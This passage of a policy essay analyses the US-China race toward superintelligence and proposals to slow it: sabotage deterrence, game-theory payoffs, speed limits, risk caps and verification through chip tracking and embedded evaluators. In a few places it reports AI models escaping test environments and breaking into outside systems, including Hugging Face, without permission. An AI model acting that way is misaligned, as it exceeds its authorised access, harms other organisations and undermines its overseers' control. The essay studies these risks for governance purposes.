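The paper's doubts about a decisive advantage are relevant to that value. AI may improve in many small steps, none of which lets a country dominate a rival one step behind. A country would then need a lead of perhaps 15 steps to dominate. Rivals can prevent such a lead by distilling the leader's models or stealing them. AI companies are generally thought to have reached only level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, whose top level would stop the most determined hackers of the best-equipped state. As long as Chinese models are only a few months behind,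 a lead large enough for domination looks unlikely. Recursive self-improvement is the main reason to think such a lead is still possible, because it might turn a lead of months into a much larger one.

Rendall and colleagues also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan for using a lead. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack, and then either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm China without unbearable losses. It would also have to want to use its lead for safety work, and they see little sign that the Trump administration wants to.

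### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that a bid for domination would invite attack, and they want to use that threat to deter it. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. A country with a superintelligence would endanger everyone if it lost control of it, and would have everyone else at its mercy if it didn't. Its rivals would have a reason to disable the project either way, and a country that expected this would not start.

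A rival could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or bribe an employee to damage the model. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists, because attack is much easier than defence. Nobody can currently protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one could take three to five times as long to build.

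They don't expect the standoff to stay peaceful on its own. Governments would need to tell each other what they would attack and how, build large data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify them. They would also need a way to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers.

That last condition may be the hardest to meet. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but a training run for a superintelligence might look like any other large training run. A state that attacked too early could start a war over a commercial product, and one that waited for proof might act too late. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the standoff would be stable only if each side could see the other's projects and sabotage them. Better secrecy or defences could therefore make it unstable.

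The threats may also be hard to believe. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a project, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues see an advantage in covert sabotage, since engineers might mistake it for one of the many faults in ordinary training runs. But a country that doesn't know it has been attacked learns nothing about its rival's resolve, and one that expects sabotage may blame its rival for a genuine fault and retaliate.

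Sabotage could still delay a dangerous project, and fear of it might persuade governments to open their data centres to inspectors. Hendrycks and colleagues hope it will, and do not intend the standoff to last for decades. On that view, their proposal is partly an argument for oversight, because the threat of sabotage is much less likely to cause a war by mistake if both sides trust someone to tell them which projects are harmless.

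### Is China in the same race?

According to ABC News, American companies are trying to build the most capable AI with the best chips and ever larger data centres, while China is trying to get cheap, open models into wide use. Rendall and colleagues write that China does not show the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race and, at least in public, does not seem determined to reach superintelligence first.

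This is only moderate evidence about China's aims. A secret military programme would leave few public signs, and a country short of advanced chips might emphasise cheap models because it can't yet compete to build the most powerful ones. Whatever China's aims, its companies' models are now close to the best American ones, so American planners who judge rivals by their capabilities will see China as a competitor.

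Talk of a race may itself make one more likely. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that such talk could be dangerous even if nobody was seriously racing, because it could encourage countries to hurry and discourage them from cooperating. In a later chapter, which Rendall and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh described the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

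Whether talk can have this effect depends on what the two countries want. Talk would change little in a prisoner's dilemma, but it could matter a great deal in a trust dilemma. If American leaders keep insisting that they must win, Chinese leaders may stop believing that the United States would hold back. With the payoffs in the table, racing would become China's better choice only if its leaders' confidence that the United States would hold back fell below 11%. If being left behind were worth −50, racing would be the better choice at any confidence below 86%.

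Some people who talk about a race benefit from doing so. OpenAI, for example, has argued that rules on the use of copyrighted material would damage America's chances against China. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated a foreign threat. But the United States and China were rivals over trade and Taiwan long before they argued about superintelligence, and Chinese companies have come close to the American ones. Such talk has probably intensified the race more than it created it. Its clearest effect is on regulation, which Trump and Mike Johnson have resisted by pointing to China.

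### Could rules for companies work on their own?

Some rules for American companies would do little or nothing to weaken the country's position in its race with China. Requiring every developer to protect its models from theft would make the public safer and the American lead more secure. Congress could also require a short delay. If every American developer paused for two weeks, as OpenAI partly did in August, the country would keep its lead even if that lead were only three months.

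If China did not slow down as well, however, a one-year slowdown would probably let its companies overtake the American ones, and the US government would come under heavy pressure to lift the rule. Stricter chip controls might allow a longer pause by holding China back, but they would also give Chinese leaders less reason to trust an American offer of joint restraint.

If an international agreement covered only companies, either government could move the work into a military laboratory, where outsiders would find it harder to see. Governments would also have to enforce the rules on their own companies, and a government that feared falling behind would be tempted to overlook a breach. Rules for companies alone could therefore ease commercial pressure for about as long as a country's lead lasts. A longer slowdown would require both governments to restrain their own projects as well as their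 companies.

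## What would an international body have to do to reduce the pressure?

An international body could bind American and Chinese developers at the same time, which neither government can do alone. But much of what international organisations do would not reduce a developer's reasons to hurry. In the formal models, developers hurry because speed helps them win a prize, because rivals and the public bear part of the added danger, and sometimes because they expect their rivals to hurry anyway. A body eases the pressure only if it weakens at least one of these reasons. It could also make the race less dangerous without slowing it, which would still be very valuable.

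*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to set out what such a body might do. Three of the eleven researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI. The team listed eight functions, matched them with existing organisations, and judged which functions would help with the rivalry that makes states reluctant to regulate AI.

| What the body does | Precedent | Would it ease rivalry between states? |
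|---|---|---|
| Assesses the science | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | No |
| Does safety research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | No |
| Sets standards and helps countries meet them | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | No |
| Builds AI or gives countries access to it | Gavi, the vaccine alliance; the international nuclear fuel bank | Maybe |
| Inspects, to check that countries comply | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Yes |
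| Controls chips and other inputs | Export controls on chips | Yes |

These were brief judgements. Ho and colleagues expected monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult, and noted that states may be less willing to agree to more intrusive monitoring. The UN's new scientific panel and policy dialogue are both among the easier measures for states to accept.

### Shared science and incident reports

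A scientific panel can change how dangerous governments and developers think the race is. If a panel persuaded the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's example that the hazard was 10% a year, not 3% as they had thought, racing would no longer be their only equilibrium. But if the panel found that the danger was smaller than people feared, an honest report would encourage racing.

The experts would also have to agree quickly. The IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. In 2023 there was much less research on the risks of advanced AI, and Ho and colleagues thought the pace of change might call for smaller and less formal panels.

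Incident reports provide evidence faster. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got onto the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents of their own (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company that discloses incidents voluntarily may look worse than a rival that doesn't. Requiring every developer to report would reduce that disadvantage.

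Compulsory reporting could also get safety warnings to people outside the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside body would have had less reason to dismiss those warnings, because it had no product to launch.

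Reports slow the race only if somebody has to act on them. Lawfare, a legal publication, describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and the others, once notified, stop work on similar models. Work resumes when the models meet agreed safety thresholds. A developer that finds a problem then loses little ground by reporting it, which removes one reason to test less thoroughly.

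### Safety standards

Common standards can make each developer's work safer but also increase the temptation to hurry. Suppose a standard halves every chance of disaster in the two-lab game, from 5%, 15% and 25% to 2.5%, 7.5% and 12.5%. If both labs are careful, each has an expected payoff of 48.75. A lab that hurries alone can expect 74, so it gains 25.25 by hurrying, up from 20.5 without the standard. Both labs still hurry, because hurrying is less dangerous than before and just as likely to win the prize.

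The public is still much better off, because the chance of disaster in a race has fallen from 25% to 12.5%. A standard like this is a good reason to have an oversight body, but it doesn't support the claim that the body would ease competitive pressure.

Some standards limit speed. If every company had to test each new model for eight weeks before release, none could gain by cutting its tests to four weeks. Companies would then compete on whatever the standard left out, such as how fast they trained the next model or how freely they used it internally before the tests began. An international body would have to keep extending its rules, but Ho and colleagues warned that international standard-setting tends to be slow. They suggested that small groups of leading AI states might have to deal with urgent risks first.

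### What a limit on speed would add

The clearest comparison between safety standards and a common rule on speed is Gan's November 2026 model of three racing labs, which covers a single dangerous period.

1. The period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it lasts 18 months.
2. Each lab divides its compute between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. Each lab's total compute doubles every six months.
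3. Powerful models are dangerous for as long as they are in use, and training a stronger one adds danger because nobody yet knows its properties. Safety research reduces both dangers. A year of it at the 5% level cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds.
4. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three hoped to gain. If there is none, one lab wins a prize that makes up half the industry's value. A lab that finishes a year ahead of a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win.

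In this model, a common rule holds every lab to the same level of capability research, the level that maximises their combined profits. The rule can be strict even if nobody cares about the public.

Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must improve safety before labs will accept it. The calculation uses cumulative hazard, the total danger over the whole period, which is 1.39 at full speed. Under a common rule, the labs accept another month if it lowers this total by 0.0025. A racing lab requires a reduction of about 0.083, 33 times as much. Of this, 0.0025 reflects impatience for income, 0.005 comes from the lab counting only a third of the danger it adds, and 0.075 compensates for falling behind in the contest for the prize.

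| Policy | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's level | 0.06% (rivals 35%) | 69 months (rivals 20) | 57% |
| Every lab must spend 25% of compute on safety | 75% | 16 months | 53.6% |
| Common rule that delays the finish by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
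| Common rule with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

(The 16 and 20 months follow from Gan's formula for how research spending affects speed.)

The safety requirement alone leaves the risk above 50%, because the labs race harder in response. Adding it to the common rule would bring the risk down to 4.1%. If only one lab holds back, the risk falls by just 27% as much as it does under the common rule. That lab removes most of the third of the danger it contributes, but its rivals slow down only a little. A voluntary promise by all three labs would not hold either.

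The common rule with no deadline comes close to a ban on capability research. Labs would use almost 95% of their compute to serve customers. AI would still reach the end of the period after 69 months because compute keeps doubling, and by then each lab would have nearly 2,900 times as much as at the start. Chip and electricity supplies are unlikely to grow that fast for almost six years, and governments are unlikely to tolerate so little research for that long. The rule with a 12-month limit is more realistic and gives about two fifths of the full reduction in risk.

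All these figures describe an invented scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI.

In a lower-risk version, racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe and a common rule cuts it to 3.8%. The rule still removes most of the danger, but the gap between racing and coordination shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. To accept a month's delay, a racing lab requires 6.9 times as much safety in return as the labs would under a common rule, down from 33 times. If the full-speed risk is below about 12%, impatience and shared harm are enough to explain the fast race without any contest for a prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, although these do not assume such a rapid transition.

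The direction of the result stays the same under many changes to the inputs. When the full-speed period lasts 36 months, for instance, a common rule extends it to 84 months and lowers the risk from 75% to 4%. But the benefit of delay depends on what safety researchers learn in the meantime, and the model assumes half of that learning needs no dedicated compute. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, and each lab picks one level of research for the whole period, so no lab can respond to a rival's cheating.

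### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the Trump administration's official term for all AI.) According to Mascellino, the accord asks each company that trains frontier models for four layers of control:

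- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, and stop them from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, although its text leaves open the possibility that laws might follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, but Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start".

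The accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. Gan therefore concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab gains as much as before from speeding up. The audits could still make the race safer, either by getting companies to spend more on safety or by making their safety work more effective. A 25% increase in the productivity of safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept their old pace. But the labs would speed up, so the chance would fall only to 66%.

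This is a fair criticism of the accord as a way to ease competition, but it would be too harsh as a judgement of the whole accord, because the model does not measure how well audits work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after staff had seen several warnings, and an outside auditor or a board committee might have made somebody act on them. A law could make the four layers compulsory, but each company would still be free to go as fast as it liked.

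### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay goes further than the accord, because the second of its three steps includes a limit on speed.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that the team can check safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed itself to this step, and Amodei wants governments to require it of the others.
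2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

The steps need not come in strict order. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers that worry people now. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

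Embedded evaluators would make it possible for companies to believe a rival's promise to go slowly, which matters most if the companies are in a stag hunt, but they would not slow anyone by themselves. The limits in the second step would remove the penalty for going slowly, at least among the companies that accept them. If the limits delayed the most powerful systems by a year, they would roughly correspond to the 12-month rule in Gan's model. That rule lowers the risk from 75% to 47% in the model, which does not include China.

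American competition law complicates the second step. Lawfare explains that an agreement is the key element of a case under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against collusion, so a lab that pauses on its own runs little legal risk. The risk grows as labs commit more firmly to one another, but restraint without such commitments achieves the least in Gan's model. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination would need government support.

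Moving from the second step to the third is the harder problem. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* criticises Amodei's preference for starting with democracies, arguing that dangers of this size extend beyond a coalition's borders. The institute wants a wider body with the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. Democracies could agree sooner if they started alone, and could test the rules on their own companies. But if they never reached the third step, the limits would last only until China was about to overtake them.

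### A cap on risk

A rule on the speed of AI development has to limit something measurable. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* compared four things a government could limit. The proposals concern American regulation, but the group also considers them promising for an international agreement.

- **All capability research.** Companies stop improving their models for a time and use all their compute to serve customers. This is the simplest rule and a stopgap.
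- **Compute for capability research.** Companies use, for example, at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves 5% for everything else. They have to publish the safety research, so that anyone who used it as cover for capability work would be handing the results to rivals.
- **AI that does AI research.** Companies may use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, to help build new ones.
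- **Assessed risk.** Companies may do what they like as long as the risk stays below a cap, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month.

The group prefers the cap on risk if a government can run it well. Several independent assessors would work inside each company and estimate the danger of its plans for the coming period. The government would then average their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

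Under such a cap, a company that wanted to move faster would have to show that doing so was safe, so better monitoring or a safer but less efficient design could put it ahead of its competitors. A limit on compute doesn't reward safety in this way. It also slows progress most early on, when the AI Futures Project thinks time is less valuable than it will be once AI systems can help with safety research.

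In the group's example, a full-speed transition has a 75% chance of leaving AI systems permanently in control, and the cap reduces this to around 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. The AI Futures Project admits that even a 1% monthly risk is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A monthly cap also doesn't limit the total risk. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the combined chance of catastrophe reaches 40% after about 17 months and about 60% after 30. With five companies, it is 57% after 17 months. So an international body would have to set a limit for the whole period and divide it among the companies, giving each a smaller monthly allowance if there were more of them or the transition took longer. Otherwise a slower transition could carry more total risk than a fast one.

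The assessments are the weakest part. Nobody has a tested method for estimating the monthly chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Companies would press the assessors for low numbers, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked, which would be hard to prove. The American and Chinese governments would also have to agree on the assessors. A crude limit on compute may be a better starting point for rivals because it leaves them less to argue about.

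The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted alone, China would need about a year to catch up, which is longer than the present lead because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. An international agreement could gain years or even decades. But during a long agreement, countries would keep accumulating compute that they do not use for capability research. If the agreement collapsed, they could switch all of it to that research at once, and the resulting race might be faster than the one the agreement had stopped.

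### Penalties

Developers who would gain by breaking a rule will keep it only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain. In the two-lab game, a lab gains 20.5 by hurrying, whatever its rival does. If a body catches half of all violations, the fine must therefore be above 41. If it catches one in five, the fine must be above 102.5, which is more than the whole prize.

Few companies could pay such a fine, and no international body could collect one from the United States or China. Exclusion from markets is more realistic. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries could refuse to import AI from places that an international body had not certified, just as they close their airspace to flights from places without ICAO certification. If a reckless winner lost just over 30% of the prize because other countries refused to buy, a lab with a careful rival would no longer gain by hurrying. If the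 rival hurried too, the loss would have to be about 55%. Countries that refused the best AI systems would also lose the benefits of using them, and some would probably import them anyway.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that certifies each country's regulation of frontier AI, and an agreement that bars countries without a certificate from importing advanced chips. This could stop developers from moving to a country with no rules. It would put much less pressure to comply on the United States, whose companies design the chips, and the pressure on China would weaken as its own chip industry improves.

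For those two countries, the main penalty for breaking an agreement would probably be that the other stopped keeping it. That could be enough only if both preferred joint restraint to a race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a draft agreement that its authors believe would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now. They concede that the political will does not yet exist and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective.

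### Sharing the prize

An international body could also make winning less important by having the winner share the prize. In the two-lab game, suppose the prize is 100, and the winner keeps about 58 and gives about 42 to the loser. A lab that hurries while the other does not still comes first 80% of the time, but its average share falls from 80 to 55, the same as if it had a 55% chance of winning the whole prize.

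| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 47.5 each | A 38.25, B 46.75 |
| **A hurries** | A 46.75, B 38.25 | 37.5 each |

Each lab now does better by being careful, whatever the other does. If B is careful, A gets 47.5 by being careful and 46.75 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 38.25 by being careful and 37.5 by hurrying. The advantage is only 0.75 in both cases, whereas it would be 5 with an equal split, so a small error in the numbers could reverse it.

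An agreement to share the winner's gains can work without anyone detecting that a lab is rushing. The difficulty is getting the winner to share once the race is over. Sharing suits commercial gains much better than strategic ones, because a company might obey a court order to hand over 42% of its gains, but a state that had just acquired a decisive military advantage could ignore any promise it had made. Such an advantage is also hard to divide.

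In Gan's model, sharing the prize could greatly reduce the risk if the winner actually did share it. In the higher-risk case, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12% if the prize no longer depended on speed, even without any limit on research. If the labs still competed but a perfect liability rule made each one account for all the danger its own research added, the chance would fall to 33%. In the lower-risk case, the liability rule would work slightly better than ending the contest, reducing the chance from 25% to about 8% rather than about 10%.

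Joint development would reduce the pressure more, since partners in a single project have no reason to race one another. Ho and colleagues thought that a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI might also ease a race between states, because falling behind would matter less to a country that could use the coalition's systems. But they doubted that a coalition could give many countries access to powerful AI without also spreading its dangerous uses. The effect on the race would also depend heavily on which countries belong. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a project led by the United States with its allies, which might end the race among American companies but would leave China facing a single, stronger rival.

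Rivals could also keep their separate companies and share what they discover. In Gan's model, labs that publish every capability finding immediately slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because no lab can get ahead and each lab's research adds to a danger that the lab takes fully into account. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, a scenario the group recommends, applies a similar idea to states and delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China declare their compute and pause the training of new models, and after long negotiations the world resumes training under rules that require frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan, at its most basic, an arms control deal that lets both countries take their time without worrying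 that the other will race ahead.

Even the plan's authors do not expect it to happen. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, they individually give it a 3% to 15% chance, and their analysis puts the chance that such an agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Publication would also give dangerous methods to anyone with enough chips to use them. It would slow the race only if it were complete, because a developer that published its old methods but kept its newest ones secret would benefit from everybody else's research and keep a private lead.

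## Could anyone check that the rules were being kept?

A lab that follows a shared rule while its rival secretly breaks it is worse off than if there were no rule. So even developers and governments that want joint restraint have reason to refuse it unless they can check on one another, a practice arms-control specialists call verification.

### How good do the checks have to be?

In the two-lab game, a lab gains 20.5 by hurrying, so a body that catches half of all violations needs a penalty above 41 to deter it. This assumes that inspectors never punish a lab that has kept the rules. If they sometimes do, a lab is deterred only by the extra chance of punishment that comes from hurrying.

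| Chance of catching a lab that hurries | Smallest penalty if inspectors make no mistakes | Smallest penalty if they also punish one careful lab in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 102.5 | 205 |
| 50% | 41 | 51.3 |
| 90% | 22.8 | 25.6 |

Mistakes matter most when detection is poor. They double the necessary penalty in the first row but add only an eighth in the last.

Several weak checks can add up to a strong one. If three independent checks each catch 30% of violations, together they catch about 66%. But if each also wrongly flags about 5% of careful labs, together they wrongly flag about 14%, so inspectors need time to investigate before anyone is penalized. They may not have much time, because punishment is no use once the violator has a decisive lead, and even a smaller hidden lead weakens a rival's threat to resume racing.

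### What would inspectors have to find out?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts with declarations, in which companies and governments would report in confidence which large data centres they have and what they use them for. Inspectors would then have to answer four questions.

1. Did the declared work happen as described?
2. Does that work comply with the rules?
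3. Are the declared data centres also doing undeclared work?
4. Does anyone have a data centre that they haven't declared?

The study covers only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months, which is roughly the scale of frontier development. Within that scope, a violator would choose the kind of violation that inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in known data centres but only 20% of those in hidden ones, the penalty has to be above 102.5 to deter violations. A penalty above 22.8 would be enough if they caught 90% in both.

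No single method answers all four questions well.

| Method | What it can show | What it needs from the host | How ready it is | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and locating chips | Who owns chips and where they are | Sales records, or chips that answer a signal | Records exist; electronic checks could take about a year | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Nothing | In use | Small sites, and what any site is doing |
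| Instruments in data centres | Whether the chips' work matches the declaration | Permission to install and protect devices | Needs more research | Margins of error and insecure hardware |
| Inspections | Which chips are at a site | Entry, preferably at short notice | In use for other purposes | Labour, and the gaps between visits |
| Reports from insiders | Almost any violation | Legal protection and private contact with inspectors | Could start soon | Depends on who knows and who will talk |
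| National intelligence | Almost any violation | Nothing | In use | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |
| Embedded evaluators | Training, internal use and safety practices | Desks, tools, records and conversations | Pilot projects | The company sets the terms |

### Counting and locating chips

New chips are the easiest thing to monitor. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that three firms make the special memory those chips need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. If a factory refused to let them, governments could try to cut off its supply of equipment.

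Chips already in use are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. They think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large and visible ones, accounts for 15% of the chips.

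An electronic check could help establish where a chip is. A trusted server at a known location sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compared ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to stop smuggling. They rated this one highly effective and not invasive, although nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

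The chip industry is less sure. In March 2026 its American trade association called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Democratic congressman Bill Foster says representatives of Nvidia, which belongs to the association, told him privately that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

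Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would require some way of verifying where exported chips are. In November, lawmakers were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that one version would give officials up to a year to impose the requirement and let them rely on "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the wording quoted from the bill supports both points.

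All of this would be useful practice for an international agreement. But an American export law doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States or chips that China makes for itself, and those are the chips each government would most want to check.

### Finding large data centres

A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of measurement, draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In the test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. They acknowledge that their 10,000-chip threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

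Whether such a site would matter depends on how much computation the rule allows. The proposals they reviewed would cap a single training run at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ calculations. If each chip does 400 trillion useful calculations a second, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would reach the lowest cap in about three days and a cap of 10²⁵ in a month, but would need almost eight years to reach the highest. Satellites could therefore help a great deal in checking a rule that restricts only the largest training runs, but much less in checking one with a lower cap.

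### Inspections and instruments

Once inspectors know about a data centre, they can visit it, count the chips and compare serial numbers with the records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classifies such visits as possible now, but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. A visit also reveals little about what the chips were calculating the month before.

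Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check compliance. Security features built into the chips could record what the chips do. Devices attached to the cables between chips could copy the data those cables carry. Or sensors could measure how much power the chips use, while inspectors rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check that the declared work accounts for the power used.

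The built-in features would give the most detail, but a government would have to trust hardware that its rival may have designed, and some existing chips might need replacing. Engineers could add sensors to existing chips, perhaps millions of them, but the measurements would be less exact. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 5% margin of error equals the work of 5,000 chips. Baker and colleagues found plausible answers to every difficulty they identified, but they expect that determined states could evade the technical methods until much more research and testing is done.

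*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring a data centre's connection to the outside world rather than monitoring each chip. This would produce evidence for checking declared work, but it would not help anyone find an undeclared data centre.

### People who know

A frontier model is hard to keep secret because so many people help to build it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini in the papers that introduced them. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 94%. With 20 people, it is 18%. These figures are only illustrative, because real employees influence one another. Recursive self-improvement is therefore a problem for verification as well as for safety, because a company whose AI systems do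 most of the research needs fewer people who could report a violation.

Inspectors could offer informers rewards and anonymity, and could interview staff regularly so that meeting an inspector would not mark anyone as an informer. This could start soon because it needs no new technology. It would probably work much less well in a country that punishes informers' families, or in a small military project whose members the government chose for their loyalty.

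Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the host country's consent. They have often discovered violations of nuclear rules and told the IAEA, whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Smaller countries might trust the United States and China to watch each other, since each would be eager to expose the other. But an agency may lose its source if it publishes its evidence, and if it doesn't publish, other governments have to take its word.

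### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for letting outsiders work inside AI companies, because the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose too early in development for tests on a finished model, just before release, to have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in the idea because it offers this service. Amodei, whose plan starts with embedded evaluators, compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

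The first results are encouraging but limited. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 to estimate how much faster the company was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, and included about fifteen interviews. The staff estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

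An agreement on pacing would need this kind of measurement. Suppose it capped companies at 1.5 times the earlier rate. METR's best estimate would suggest a violation, but the uncertainty is too great to prove one. Negotiators would have to limit something inspectors can measure more precisely, such as compute, or accept that inspectors could detect only large violations.

OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced a pilot with four organisations: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of them seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that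 Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but whom the company has not approved in advance. This rule might well deter an employee from reporting something serious.

OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Apollo did secure one important right, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If Apollo can't confirm what an employee said and OpenAI declines to vouch for it, Apollo may not publish the information but may say that OpenAI declined to vouch for it.

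These pilots are good evidence that outsiders can work inside a frontier developer without halting its operations, but weak evidence that the method would succeed between rival states. The companies invited the evaluators, agreed the terms and can end the arrangement. Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on American non-profits working by invitation, and no evaluator has comparable access to a military laboratory.

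### Openness and secrecy

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk at Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed more than it had to, but its stated reason is sensible, since a report that helped rivals go faster would defeat the purpose of slowing down.

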